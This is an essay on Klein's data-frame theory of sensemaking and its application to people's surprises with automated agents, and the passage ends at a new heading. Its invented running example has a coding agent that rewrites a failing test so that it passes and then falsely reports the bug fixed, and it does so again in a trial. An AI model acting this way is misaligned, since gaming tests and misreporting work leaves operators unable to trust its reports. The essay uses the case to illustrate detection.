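# The data-frame theory of sensemaking and how people understand automated agents

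## What are sensemaking, data and frames?

The data-frame theory of sensemaking is a psychological account of how people work out what is going on around them. The American psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed it in the early 2000s, drawing on cases involving soldiers, nurses, fire commanders and people who had got lost. According to the theory, a person picks certain signals out of a situation (the data) and has a structure that explains them (the frame). Each depends on the other, and problems arise when the data no longer fit the frame.

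Most of those cases concern fires, sick infants and enemy units, not automated agents. But someone whose autopilot turns the wrong way, or whose software agent cancels the wrong booking, faces much the same task. Something has happened that does not fit what they expected, and they may have to act before they can fully explain it.

### The basic terms

*Sensemaking* is the effort to understand how events connect, so as to anticipate what comes next and act well. A woman who comes home to an open front door and a light upstairs is sensemaking when she wonders who is inside. Klein defined it in 2006 as a "motivated, continuous effort to understand connections" (reproduced in the Cynefin wiki's *Schools of sense-making*) and in 2007 as "the deliberate effort to understand events" (quoted from the theory's main statement in Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake*, an essay for business readers).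 "Continuous" and "deliberate" are hard to reconcile, since people do not puzzle over everything. Hutton (2019), in *Macrocognitive Models of Expertise*, a handbook chapter on how experts think at work, uses the narrower, deliberate sense. Klein's team originally wanted to describe the moment when someone realises that what they believed was happening is not happening, rather than the monitoring of a situation that unfolds as expected.

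*Data* are the signals a person picks out of a situation. The woman on the path can see both that the door is open and what colour it is, but only the fact that it is open is a datum for her. A *frame* is the explanatory structure that links data together and guides what a person looks for. It can be a story, a script, a map or a plan. *Instructional Methods for Training Sensemaking Skills* (Phillips and Battaglia, 2003) gives the example of a script for eating out. A customer who knows the script expects to wait for a table, then order drinks, then food, and so infers without being told that the stranger who walks up with menus is the host.

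A few data, called *anchors*, are enough to evoke a frame. A menu in the window and some laid tables would evoke the restaurant frame. People use three or four anchors at most, as Matuschak records in *Klein et al*, reading notes on the theory's main statement.

An *anomaly* is an observation that does not fit the current frame, or that breaks an expectation the frame produced. Attfield, Fields and Baber give an everyday example in *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking*. A friend loves museums, talks about them often and keeps a shelf of museum guides. On a trip to another city, this friend turns down a museum because it sounds dull. The refusal makes no sense until it emerges that the friend only likes natural history, and this was a museum of culture. This new information changes the picture of the friend, so the same refusal now makes sense.

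### Neither data nor frame comes first

Gary Klein's *Data-Frame Theory*, a short page on his website, gives the theory's main claim, that people fit data into a frame and also fit a frame around the data. He and his colleagues were arguing against the familiar view that raw data arrive first and interpretation follows. Hutton finds this view, popularly called "connecting the dots", in a US Army field manual, where data become information, then knowledge and finally understanding. Hutton argues that someone must first recognise which pieces of data are dots, which is easy in hindsight but hard amid noise.

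Attfield and colleagues use an example from Klein's team in which three people are at the same house fire. The fire commander watches the fire's intensity because crew members are at risk. The arson investigator looks at the colour of the smoke, which may point to an accelerant. The insurance agent looks at the extent of the damage and what the owners could still recover. Each person picks out different data about the fire, rather than interpreting a neutral list that all three share.

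Knowledge makes as much difference as purpose. During a Marine Corps exercise in the desert, a young sergeant saw an enemy tank take cover and reported it to headquarters. A brigadier general who was observing the exercise saw the same tank. He knew that tanks tend not to operate alone, so he searched the positions from which another tank could watch over it, and found a second one. From that pair he worked out where the next section was likely to be, and he kept going until he had found a whole hidden company and, behind it, a camouflaged logistics post. Commoncog reprints the case from Klein's work. The sergeant saw the same desert but had no frame for choosing which parts of it to search.

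In *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*, Klein, Moon and Hoffman (2006) call the relation between data and frames a "two-way street". Frames shape the relevant data, but data also force frames to change, so people don't make their data up. A student pilot's flight over Ohio, which Phillips and Battaglia describe at length, shows both effects.

The pilot, Joe, was flying a Cessna alone to an airport about 45 minutes to the south. The first town below him looked a little too large for the one on his map, but he thought it had probably grown. The first runway pointed 20 or 30 degrees away from the direction he expected, which did not bother him either. Half an hour in, he passed over a runway more than 45 degrees off and began to suspect that he was lost. His instruments showed him on course and seemed to be working, so he paid more attention to the ground and noticed trees. He reasoned that farmers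 had cleared all the flat land in Ohio, so wooded land must be hilly, and his map put the higher ground to the east. He became sure only at the Ohio River, where he could compare the bends and the factory smokestacks with the map. He was 30 to 40 miles east of where he had meant to be. After he landed, mechanics found that the directional gyroscope, which shows the aircraft's heading, was off by about 20 degrees.

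Joe could see the towns and runways from the start. While he believed he was on course, he took them as slightly odd signs that he was in the right place. The trees became data only after he began to doubt that frame and looked for something to test it with. One pilot's recollection cannot prove a theory, but the flight suggests how a frame can fail even though it affects which signals a person notices and how much weight they give them. The frame doesn't change where the river is, so a person can still find evidence against it.

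### Mental models and situation awareness

People in this field use two older terms for neighbouring ideas, and it is easy to mix them up with frames and sensemaking.

A *mental model* is an understanding of how something works. A cyclist has a mental model of a brake if she knows that the lever pulls a cable and the cable presses two pads against the rim. *Frame* is the broader word, since a map or a restaurant script can organise data without containing any causes. In the theory's main statement, according to Matuschak, a mental model is one kind of frame. Phillips and Battaglia instead say that a frame consists of several *fragmentary mental models*, local pieces of causal knowledge that a person combines when a situation calls for them. Joe's rule about trees and flat land is one such fragment. Their account is more useful for thinking about machines, because few people who use a complicated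 machine have a complete mental model of it. In *FOCUS*, the final report of the Army project behind the theory, Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007) consider a comprehensive mental model of a complex, open system unrealistic and think that even most experts rely on fragments.

The word *frame* is also ambiguous. Attfield and colleagues object that it covers both general knowledge and someone's picture of one particular situation. A blank pre-flight checklist is a frame in the general sense, while the same checklist filled in before a flight describes one aircraft on one day. Their objection seems right, and the distinction matters in practice because a pilot can know how an autopilot behaves in each mode and still be wrong about which mode it is in now.

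*Situation awareness* is a person's current knowledge of their surroundings. For example, a driver may know that there is a cyclist on the left and a lorry closing from behind. Sensemaking is a process that may or may not produce such knowledge. Mica Endsley, whose model of situation awareness is widely used in the design of displays and automated systems, distinguished the state from the process in 1995, in a passage quoted in Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness*. She called the process "situation assessment". Phillips and Battaglia rejected that name because they thought it still implied that people take in data passively and turn them into understanding step by step. Both sides therefore accept the distinction but disagree about how the process works. In a 2015 review that also covers sensemaking, Endsley responded to critics of her model and attributed their objections to misunderstandings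 of it.

### Where the theory came from

The American organisational theorist Karl Weick (1936–2026) made the word "sensemaking" prominent. In *Sensemaking in Organizations* (1995), he listed seven properties of sensemaking, including that it is social, retrospective, and driven more by plausibility than by accuracy. Weick studied how members of organisations arrive at a shared meaning, mostly after the event, whereas Klein asks what one person does with a frame that a surprise has just called into doubt, while there is still a decision to make. The two accounts overlap, since Weick already described an alternation between particulars and explanations, similar to that between data and frames.

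Klein studied decisions before he studied sensemaking. In the 1980s he and his co-workers interviewed experienced fire commanders about 156 decision points. Hutton reports that the commanders matched the scene to earlier ones and did what had worked before in 80 per cent of these cases, and compared options in only 12 per cent. This research led to the recognition-primed decision model, which was less useful for explaining what experts do when no match comes to mind or when an expectation fails. Hutton treats the data-frame theory as, in part, a fuller explanation of what they do then.

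The main work took place between June 2001 and June 2004, when the US Army Research Institute for the Behavioral and Social Sciences paid Klein's company to study sensemaking. The team began with a model called FOCUS, short for Framework for Observing, Comprehending, and Understanding Situations. Sieck and colleagues write that during the first year the team found that FOCUS missed important elements of the process and replaced it with a data-frame model. By the second year the new model had grown to six activities, such as elaborating, questioning and preserving a frame. The Army institute published the final report in May 2007, with FOCUS still in the title.

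Dates for the theory vary as a result. Gary Klein gives 2006, the year he, Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman published a pair of essays in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, but Phillips and Battaglia had described the model at a conference in 2003. *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 2005) cited the manuscript of a long chapter by Klein, Jennifer Phillips, Erica Rall and Deborah Peluso. That chapter, *A Data-Frame Theory of Sensemaking*, appeared in 2007 and is the main statement of the theory.

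### When the surprise comes from a machine

An *automated agent* is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions for a person. Autopilots and warehouse robots are automated agents, and so is a program that uses a language model to read someone's mail and book their flights. Joe's gyroscope is not one, since it only displays a heading. The *operator* is the person who uses, supervises or works alongside the agent. Operators need not be professionals, so anyone who owns a robot vacuum cleaner is its operator. An *automation surprise* is an event in which automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do what the operator expected. For example, the vacuum cleaner might unexpectedly stop halfway across the living room and drive back to its dock.

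Its owner can frame this in several ways. Perhaps a rug has bunched up and blocked the way, and the machine responded correctly. Perhaps a dirty sensor is detecting a wall that isn't there. Or perhaps the owner drew a boundary in the app last month and has forgotten it, or never understood what it would do. Each frame leads the owner to check something different (the floor, the sensor or the settings) and calls for a different remedy.

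Joe had the same possible explanations over Ohio. The towns might have grown, an instrument might have failed, or he might not be where he thought he was. He first considered the towns. Later he checked the instruments, and because they seemed fine, he kept his wrong frame for longer than the view from the window justified. An instrument was in fact at fault, and it had misled him about where he was. When an automated agent does something unexpected, its operator also has to work out whether the event, the agent or the operator's own understanding is at fault, often while the agent carries on acting.

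## How do people keep, question and replace a frame?

A frame can start from a single fact, or anchor, and a new anchor can lead to a different explanation. In a case that Commoncog reprints from the theory's main statement, two Army helicopters collided during a night exercise, and everyone in one of them died. Captain B., who was on the battalion staff, tried to work out what had happened. At first he knew only that it had been dark, and he suspected that night-vision goggles had led one pilot to drift into the other helicopter. Then he heard that the weather had been bad and thought the aircraft had probably flown into cloud. Later he learned that they had stayed below the cloud and that the rearmost helicopter was carrying a load on a sling, so he decided that the weight had kept it from slowing down in time.

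The sling story didn't explain why the helicopter carrying the load flew last, since a helicopter that manoeuvres badly should fly in front. The wind had shifted, so the formation had to make a U-turn before landing, and the load would come down in the right place only if its helicopter flew last. Nobody had rehearsed this manoeuvre. The lead helicopter went into the turn fast, the next two broke away, and the one with the sling load carried on and hit the leader.

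According to Sieck and colleagues, one or two key data are enough to call up the first frame. That frame then affects what the person asks. While Captain B. was still thinking about cloud, he had no reason to look into the order of the aircraft. It mattered to him only once he had a story about a sling load. A frame also produces expectations (here, that the clumsiest aircraft should lead), and when an expectation fails, the person can see that the frame is wrong or incomplete.

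Captain B. built his stories from fragmentary mental models, such as the ideas that a sling load makes a helicopter slow to stop and that a change of wind changes the landing approach. Sieck and colleagues call the result a "just-in-time" mental model. The combination can be false even if every fragment is true. For example, goggles do make night flying harder, but they did not explain this crash.

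The theory distinguishes six things people do with a frame: they elaborate it, question it, preserve it, compare it with another, seek a new one, or reframe. These activities have no fixed order, and in many episodes people only elaborate the frame.

An invented example can show all six. Suppose Ruth, a programmer, looks after an online shop that delivers free on orders of €50 or more. One of her tests (short programs that check other programs) places an order for exactly €50 and checks that delivery is free. The shop charges €4.95 for delivery, so the test fails. Ruth asks a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read and change code, to fix the bug. A few minutes later, the agent reports that it has fixed the bug and that every test passes.

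### Elaborating and questioning

*Elaborating* a frame means adding to it. People do this when they have accepted a frame, often without noticing that they have, and it still has gaps. They look for more data and infer what they can't see. Ruth's frame is that the agent repairs programs, and its anchors are the report of success and the row of passed tests. She hasn't looked at the change yet, but she infers that it probably replaced "more than €50" with "€50 or more". She drafts a message to tell customer service that the overcharging has stopped.

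The first anchors may mislead, and everything added later rests on them. The theory's main statement, as quoted by Commoncog, describes a 1998 study of intelligence analysts by Patterson and colleagues. When the first articles an analyst read were misleading, the rest of the analysis was often distorted too, because the first frame shaped the later searches. Sieck and colleagues call this the "garden path", where a person relies on data that are inaccurate or that fit several frames equally well. Ruth's anchors fit more than one frame, because every test would pass whether the agent had repaired the program or had done something to the tests instead.

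Looking for what the frame predicts is not a mistake in itself. Klein's team argues that what looks like confirmation bias, the tendency to gather evidence for what one already believes, may be someone using a frame to guide a search. Commoncog goes further and claims that confirmation bias doesn't exist, which doesn't follow from that argument. Such a search can expose an error only if the frame predicts something definite and the person checks whether it is there. Ruth's frame meets the first condition because it predicts a change in the file that calculates delivery charges.

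*Questioning* begins when data do not fit the frame, most clearly when an expectation fails. Before publishing the repair, Ruth opens the list of changed files and finds only one file, the test. The test used to expect a charge of zero and now expects €4.95.

At this point she knows only that something is wrong. Phillips and Battaglia point out that the fault may lie in the frame or in the data, or that the situation may have changed. The agent may not repair programs in the way she thought, the list may be incomplete, or a colleague may have changed the delivery rule this morning. Questioning goes wrong if the person settles on one explanation too early, and it may not start at all if each discrepancy is small and the person judges each one separately. Joe, the student pilot, did this with the first town and the first runway.

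### Preserving a frame

*Preserving* a frame means keeping it after data have called it into doubt. The person may decide that the data are faulty, or may explain them away with an argument called a *knowledge shield*.

Chinn and Brewer (1993), in *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, give the most detailed account of the forms it can take. They collected cases from the history of science, psychology and classrooms and sorted people's reactions to contrary data into seven kinds. The person accepts the data and changes the theory in only one of the seven. Their list was written for theories of the physical world, such as the idea that heavy things fall faster, but it applies easily to Ruth's view of her agent.

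| Response to the anomaly | What Ruth might do |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | Close the list of files and publish the change |
| Reject it | Decide that the list has not loaded properly |
| Exclude it | Decide that test files have no bearing on whether the agent repairs programs |
| Hold it in abeyance | Make a note to look into it next week |
| Reinterpret it | Suppose that the agent had already repaired and saved the program, and was now only tidying up |
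| Change the frame at the edges | Conclude that the agent repairs programs, except where money is involved |
| Accept it and change the frame | Stop believing that the agent repairs programs |

Some of these responses would be sensible. A list of changes can be incomplete, so Ruth has reason to suspect it before she suspects the agent. The physicist Richard Muller, whom Chinn and Brewer quote, reckoned that a scientist who dismisses all claims of great discoveries out of hand "will be right 95% of the time". The figure is a guess, but the reasoning is sound, because instruments fail, people misread them, and someone who gave up a good frame at every odd reading would not keep one for long.

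Muller's rule doesn't help in the other 5 per cent of cases. In 1980 Luis Alvarez and colleagues reported unusual amounts of iridium in rock from the end of the Cretaceous period, and argued that a meteor or comet had caused the mass extinction at that time. At a later conference on mass extinctions, which Alvarez attended, the palaeontologists did not mention iridium.

So it matters how a person tells a faulty reading from a faulty frame. Two studies that Chinn and Brewer review suggest that people often don't try very hard to do this. In Pickering and Monts's study, chemistry undergraduates obtained correct results that contradicted their beliefs. Of these students, 45 per cent declared the results wrong, and almost half of those could give only a vague reason or none. Gorman gave people a rule to discover and told them that any result contradicting their hypothesis had a 20 per cent chance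 of being an error. They often threw such results out, although by Gorman's figure four in five were sound. A known error rate lets people dismiss any result they dislike as an error.

Some knowledge shields come with a way of testing them. In a French classroom study by Johsua and Dupin, pupils believed that a light bulb uses up electric current. When their teacher put a meter on each side of the bulb, the two readings were the same. The pupils blamed the equipment, and one proposed changing the bulb and the battery. The equipment was not at fault, but the suggestion was good because new parts would have given the same readings, leaving the pupils no reason to blame the equipment. Ruth does something similar. She reloads the list, which still shows one file. Then she places a trial order for €50, and the shop charges her €4.95.

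If she went on defending the frame after that, she would be close to *fixation*, which means staying with a frame one should have given up. Sieck and colleagues describe how fixation grows in people who are lost. A driver who is wrong about where he is mistakes the next church for the one on his map, then has to misread the next junction to match, with each new error supporting the one before. They call explaining away such discrepancies "bending the map".

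Fixation and justified persistence can feel the same to the person involved. They are easy to tell apart afterwards, when everyone knows where the driver was. At the time, a better guide is whether evidence could prove the person's excuses wrong. For example, "the list may be incomplete" could be proved wrong, and it was, but no evidence could rule out "there must be some good reason for it."

People can also discount good data for sensible reasons. Sieck and colleagues describe a US Army major in Afghanistan in 2002. According to official reports, a provincial governor was meeting enemies of the United States, and most of the major's colleagues concluded that the governor was hostile too. The major thought he was an opportunist who did not realise how the meetings looked. In August the governor indirectly told a junior officer that he wanted to change the attitude that anyone who does wrong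 once will do it again, and that he would go on meeting everyone with a stake in the region. This meant he was trying to improve relations, which the major eventually came to believe. At the time, however, the major gave the conversation little weight because the officer who had held the meeting was junior and from another unit.

### Seeking and comparing

*Seeking* a frame begins when a person has rejected the old one and has no replacement ready. The person looks for new anchors and for fragments of knowledge that might connect them. Ruth no longer believes that the agent repaired the program, but she can't yet explain what it did. She remembers that tests go out of date when the rules they check change, and from this she builds the frame that the agent judged the test outdated. She also remembers that someone can make a failing test pass by changing either the program or the test, and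 from this she builds the frame that the agent does whatever makes tests pass.

People who lack the right fragments cannot build the right frame, however hard they look. A shop owner who had never seen a test would have concluded only that "it didn't work". The search also goes wrong when someone seizes on the first anchor they find, as Captain B. did with the dark and then with the weather. He recovered because he kept collecting facts, although he was under no pressure to act on his early stories.

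Commoncog reports from the main statement that people find it difficult to reuse a datum that has anchored one frame as an anchor for another. Ruth took "Every test passes" as evidence that the work was done. To make progress, she has to see that the agent could have caused the same message without doing the work.

*Comparing* frames means trying to fit the same data into two or more of them. It starts when a second frame becomes believable before the first has collapsed, or when a search turns up several candidates at once. Commoncog reprints a neonatal intensive care nurse's account of a long comparison. She was looking after a premature baby who had been doing very well. At half past two the baby lay limp in her mother's arms and hardly looked at her. The monitors and the blood pressure were normal. Over the next hour and a half the baby's colour changed, and the nurse found undigested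 food in the baby's stomach. She thought being held by her mother might have kept the baby's feed from settling. When the abdomen swelled, the staff gave suppositories in case the baby was constipated. The swelling went down, but the baby was still grey and kept pausing in her breathing. Laboratory tests then confirmed an infection.

The nurse had two frames, one in which the baby was fine and one in which the baby was falling ill. For a time, the first frame could explain each symptom. The suppositories were both a treatment and a test of that frame, because a baby who was only constipated should have recovered.

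Experienced doctors compare diagnoses more systematically. They keep in mind what Klein's team calls a *logical competitor set*, a group of diseases that share the same symptoms, and look for findings that separate them. This helps because they then link the symptoms to the whole set instead of treating them as anchors for a single disease. According to Commoncog, even experts perform worse when they hold more than two or three frames at once. A comparison can also go wrong if it leaves out the true explanation or dwells on data that all the frames explain.

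Ruth therefore looks for data that her two frames explain differently. If the agent judged the test outdated, it should have found a newer rule somewhere. She finds one in the shop's terms. The shop now offers free delivery on orders "over €50", which would make a charge on exactly €50 correct. This fits the more flattering frame well, but the agent's log lists every file it opened, and the page of terms is not among them.

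The log doesn't settle the question, because the agent could have relied on the program itself as evidence of the new rule. So Ruth does what Phillips and Battaglia call "shaking the tree", acting on a situation to get more data. In a spare copy of the shop, she changes the code so that it charges €30 for two €10 items, then asks the agent to fix the bug that makes the price test fail. No change in the shop's rules could make €30 the right answer. The agent changes the test to expect €30 and reports success.

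### Reframing

*Reframing* means replacing one frame with another. It happens when a rival has become more convincing than the current frame, or when a search has produced a frame that is better than having none. Reframing also changes what the data mean to the person. According to Sieck and colleagues, people can adopt new anchors, recover data they had discarded, reinterpret data they had kept, and revise their goals.

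All four happen to Ruth once she accepts that the agent does whatever makes tests pass. The edit in the spare copy becomes her main anchor. She now sees the importance of a detail she had dismissed as tidying up, which is that the agent changed a test file last week while dealing with a tax bug in under a minute. "Every test passes" still counts as data, but it is weak evidence about the program if the agent was free to rewrite the tests. An hour ago her goal was to publish one repair, and now it is to find out which of the earlier repairs were real. She also has to ask the shop's owner whether an order of exactly €50 should be delivered free, because her new frame doesn't answer that question.

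The major in Afghanistan recovered a discarded datum in much the same way. In late August he and a senior officer met the governor themselves. The governor named everyone he had been meeting except the adversaries, and the two officers took the omission as a tactful sign that he understood their concern. The senior officer believed the governor was building bridges, and the major, who trusted this officer's judgement, came to agree. What the governor had told the junior officer weeks before now fitted this explanation. Sieck and colleagues treat it as the true one, though it rests on the two officers' interpretation of a conversation.

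Another of their cases shows how a new frame can change a goal. In Kosovo in 2002, US forces were withdrawing the armoured escort from a bus that took Serb students to college. They tried to reassure the students with videos of the aerial surveillance that would protect them instead. The number of passengers fell from between 60 and 80 a day to ten. The forces had assumed that college students decide for themselves whether to travel, but their mothers were keeping them at home. The forces needed to reassure the parents, and better videos for the students would not have helped.

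A new frame can be as wrong as the old one. In his first reframing, Captain B. switched his explanation from the dark to the weather, which was no closer to the truth. Ruth could also easily go too far and conclude that nothing the agent has ever written is sound. Two edited tests, one of them in an artificial trial, would not justify that conclusion.

### When does a story become too hard to believe?

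The six activities describe what people do with a frame, but not how much contrary evidence it takes before they give it up. Sieck and colleagues acknowledged in 2007 that they still needed to describe more precisely how the activities work. Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues provide part of that description in *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking* (2023), where they say that people give up a story when it takes too much effort to imagine how one step led to the next.

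In this model, a person who is surprised builds a story as a chain of states leading to the outcome that needs explaining. For each transition, the person imagines the earlier state and how it would develop. If the known causes lead smoothly to the next state, the transition seems plausible. If they don't, there is a *plausibility gap*, which the person feels as strain. People try to close a gap by gathering more information, looking for flaws in the data that exposed it, making assumptions, or adding detail to the story, and these repairs need to be plausible too.

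When a story is false, anomalies tend to accumulate, and each one needs another repair. Eventually the story needs so many repairs that the person loses faith in it. Klein and colleagues call this "snap-back", a term they borrow from earlier work by Cohen and others. The person then looks for a new story, or becomes more willing to consider one they had been dismissing.

Ruth's first story is such a chain. The program overcharges and the test fails, so the agent reads both files, corrects the program, and reports success once the test passes. The correction step is wrong, because the program is unchanged. Ruth could suppose that the agent saved a repair separately, but then the trial order should have been free, and she would need a further assumption to explain why it wasn't. In the story where the agent does whatever makes tests pass, each step follows from the one before, and she needs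 no extra assumptions.

The model also explains why people stop looking for explanations, even though there is always a further "why" to ask. Klein and colleagues propose that people stop when the story seems plausible enough. Earlier descriptions of the data-frame theory, as Matuschak records in the reading notes, were stricter, requiring data and frame to match with no key data left unexplained. The newer rule is more realistic about people in a hurry and makes it easier to see how they can stop at a false story.

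This can go badly wrong, as it did in 1988 aboard the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser. Its captain had to decide whether an approaching aircraft was a commercial airliner or a military plane preparing to attack. Some data contradicted each story. On Klein's reading, the captain found it harder to explain away the data that contradicted the airliner story, so he rejected that story. The ship shot down the aircraft, which was an Iranian airliner. How much strain a person feels when explaining data away depends on the causes they know about and the data they have, so the more comfortable story can be false. It therefore matters that Ruth tried the agent on a second bug and did not rely on how smoothly the story ran.

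The evidence for the model is thin. Klein and colleagues had gathered 73 written accounts of people explaining surprising or complicated things, without fixed criteria for choosing them. For the new model they picked the 23 with the richest detail and the most reliable sources, including the crash of Air France flight 447 and an account of how the Go-playing program AlphaGo works. Gary Klein reviewed all 23 alone, imagining himself in each case as the person trying to understand, and derived the model from what he found. He had already spent two decades working on frames, so he was likely to find something compatible with them, and no second reader checked the result.

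The paper makes predictions that could fail. One is that people abruptly stop trying to close a gap once the pieces fit together, rather than stopping gradually. Another is that the gaps people notice follow the steps of a story more closely than they follow probabilities or logical arguments. The third, that people who differ in curiosity or in tolerance for uncertainty will also differ in their plausibility judgments, is too loose to be a strong test of the model. Klein and colleagues also concede a limit that matters for complicated machines. A story usually follows a single chain of causes, so people who think in stories can miss an event that several causes produced together.

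### Surprise as explanatory work

Strain may make people abandon a story, and it may also be what they feel when they are first surprised. Foster and Keane (2013), in *Surprise! You've Got Some Explaining to Do*, propose that surprise is a person's sense of how much mental work it takes to explain an event. Suppose you come home and the walls are a different colour. If you hired decorators that morning, you are not surprised. If you hired nobody, but your family has been smirking for weeks, you are somewhat surprised, because you can suspect a prank. If you have no explanation at all, you are very surprised. The more familiar view is that surprise depends on how improbable an event is or how far it departs from what the person expected.

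Foster and Keane tested their idea on students who read nine very short stories and rated the endings from 1 (not surprised) to 7 (very surprised). In one story, a woman swims in the sea, dries herself and notices that her skin has turned red or, in the other version, turquoise. In the first experiment, endings with familiar explanations, like the red skin, averaged 3.9, and the stranger endings averaged 5.7. This result fits both views, since turquoise skin is both harder to explain and less probable than sunburn.

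In a second comparison, half of the 40 students had to write down the first explanation they could think of before rating their surprise, while the others answered simple questions about the story. Those who explained were less surprised (4.4 against 5.3), although the endings were the same. A repeat with 60 students found an effect about half as large (5.1 against 5.6). Improbability alone would not predict this effect, because inventing a reason for turquoise skin does not make it any more common. The repeat also varied whether the character was doing something routine or unusual, on the theory that a vivid picture of the normal course of events affects surprise, but this made no difference.

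The students were rating two-line stories with nothing at stake, so their ratings are weak evidence about pilots or programmers. Still, they suggest a risk for anyone who has just seen a machine do something odd. The students' explanations did not have to be right, and nobody checked them. If explaining an event also makes it less surprising at work, Ruth could have made herself less surprised by thinking "it must have been tidying up the test", without finding out anything about what the agent did.

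## How good is the evidence for the theory?

Gary Klein and his colleagues built the data-frame theory mostly from cases. They had come across hundreds of examples of nurses, fire commanders, soldiers and sailors working out what was going on, and looked for what these people had in common. These cases show that people sometimes do what the theory describes, but not how often, and they can't rule out that another theory would describe the same people equally well. To find that out, researchers have to give different people the same events and predict the results. The Army project behind the theory did some of this, and a few researchers outside it have run experiments relevant to the same questions.

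### Do experts make sense of things differently?

Sieck and colleagues report that in the project's first year, the team interviewed 12 Army specialists, six experts and six novices, in information operations, the branch that tries to influence what people in a conflict zone believe. The participants read 11 to 17 short situation reports, one at a time, and said what they made of them. The team based the reports on real peacekeeping incidents in Bosnia and mixed several stories with messages that didn't develop into a story. In one scenario, a sewage problem at a refugee camp led to a cholera outbreak, and refugees carried the disease to another camp.

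The experts did not reason in more complex ways than the novices, though Phillips and Battaglia record that the team had expected them to. Both groups inferred effects from causes and causes from effects, and both tried to connect even the messages that led nowhere. The difference was that the experts knew more. They found more connections, doubted reports that the novices accepted, and thought about what the Army could do. The novices tended to treat the events as a puzzle to solve and were more likely to dismiss an important message as noise.

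This result fits the idea that people build frames from fragments of knowledge, since someone with more fragments can build a richer frame by the same methods. But with only six people in each group, the team would have missed all but a very large difference, so their failure to find different strategies doesn't show that the groups used the same ones.

The team's use of the result is also a problem. It had predicted a difference between experts and novices, found none, and then listed "Experts do not differ from novices in their sensemaking strategies" among the model's own assertions. In the third year, the team coded the same interviews again, this time with 11 participants, and again found that experts and novices were similar. Sieck and colleagues write that the model had anticipated this finding and that the finding was consistent with the first-year evidence. But both findings came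 from the same interviews, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

### Are there really six activities?

The first version of the model had four parts. It drew on these interviews and on 14 accounts of getting lost while driving, which researchers at Klein's own company had volunteered. In the second year, the team interviewed more officers and went back to its older files on fire commanders, nurses and naval crews. Each member looked for anything the model fitted badly or left out, and the team revised the model until it had the six activities. Sieck and colleagues conclude that the six appear to be "necessary and sufficient" to cover the sensemaking they had witnessed in three years.

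The team had revised the list until it covered those cases, so it isn't surprising that the six were sufficient. A fairer test would use new cases that someone else had collected. Many of the old cases were also people's memories, and someone who knows how an event turned out may remember a moment of doubt as much clearer than it was at the time.

Researchers would have to be able to tell the six activities apart before they could show that all six are necessary. The team tried to do this in the third year. Two coders who did not know the hypotheses split the transcripts into single ideas and labelled each one. The data did not support dividing them into six activities, so the team used three instead.

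| Activity | Share of novices' sensemaking remarks | Share of experts' sensemaking remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Elaborating | 61% | 64% |
| Questioning | 37% | 32% |
| Comparing | 2% | 5% |

Even these figures probably overstate how much people questioned their frames. The coders never used their label for remarks that pointed out an anomaly. The remarks the team counted as questioning were requests for information, admissions of not understanding, and comments about having changed one's mind. A request for information could equally be elaborating, which in the model includes looking for more data. The coders worked from summaries that people gave after several reports, so a brief surprise might have gone unrecorded. Still, the theory is mainly about what people do when an expectation fails, and these transcripts contain no clear example of someone noticing such a failure.

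The coders first worked separately. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.70 for the kind of remark and 0.52 for which story it belonged to. They then settled their disagreements by discussion, but this didn't make the doubtful remarks any clearer.

Sieck and colleagues also conclude from this analysis that experts work out what is happening before they decide what to do, whereas novices mix the two. On average, experts' remarks about what to do came 13 places later than their remarks about what was going on, compared with about four places later for novices. But a difference this large would appear about one time in ten even if experts and novices did not really differ, and researchers usually require a chance of less than one in 20. The report's summary states the conclusion as a finding without mentioning that the result missed this threshold.

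### The governor and the bus

In the third year, researchers also collected new data from 60 people. Twenty were laypeople from around Dayton, Ohio, with no military background. Another 23 were novices who had almost finished their training in information operations, and 17 had worked in the field. Colleagues had picked out four of these 17 as experts, though several participants said the field was too new to have any. Everyone read two cases, thought aloud about them and rated their own confidence. One case was about the Afghan governor who met enemies of the United States, and the other was about the Serb students in Kosovo who stopped taking the bus. The people originally involved had misread both situations.

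Some evidence suggested that the governor was hostile (the meetings, an absence of two or three weeks, and an evasive answer) and some that he was friendly. Of the people with field experience, 77 per cent questioned the evidence of hostility, compared with 65 per cent of the novices and 45 per cent of the laypeople. The difference between the field group and the laypeople falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The groups differed more clearly in how many people said they needed to take Afghan culture into account: 53 per cent of the field group, 22 per cent of the novices and 5 per cent of the laypeople.

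But the novices considered the fewest explanations, fewer even than the laypeople, so open-mindedness did not simply increase with experience. Only 17 per cent of the novices considered that the governor might support the United States, compared with half of the laypeople. Their training may have given them a suspicious frame before they had the experience to question it, but the study can't show this. The officers eventually accepted the explanation that the governor was building bridges between factions. Only three of the 60 participants, including one layperson, suggested anything like it.

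In the bus case, the coders looked for two questions: why the students had stopped riding, and whether someone else was making the decision for them.

| Group | People | Asked why students had stopped | Asked who really decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 20 | 10% | 5% |
| Novices | 23 | 4% | 9% |
| Field experience, not experts | 13 | 23% | 23% |
| Experts | 4 | 50% | 50% |

"Who decides?" matters because it challenges an assumption inside the frame. The US forces believed that students would ride if they felt safe. They could have asked many sensible questions about the videos, the posters or the new route and still assumed that the students were the people to persuade. Even talking to the students did not expose the mistake at first, because they blamed poor security, which fitted the frame. Some of them mentioned their mothers only after the commander told his interviewers to find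 out why the students felt unsafe.

Two of the four experts asked each question, but with so few experts, it is safer to compare everyone who had field experience with everyone who didn't. Five of the 17 people with experience asked each question, compared with three of the 43 without it. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, but the gap could come from knowledge rather than a general skill at questioning frames, since people who run information campaigns have to find out whose opinion counts.

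Only three participants suggested the right answer, that the students' families were deciding, and people with field experience were no more likely to suggest it than the others. This is partly because the exercise gave participants nobody to ask, so they could not get an answer to even a good question.

The "right answer" is also less certain than the scoring implies. After soldiers visited about 80 homes to reassure the parents, the number of riders rose only to between 20 and 30 a day, at most half the normal number. It returned to normal only the following year, when the forces added random escorts and extra patrols. The mothers were clearly important, but the students' first answer, that there wasn't enough security, also seems to have been true.

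### What happens when people try to explain the anomaly?

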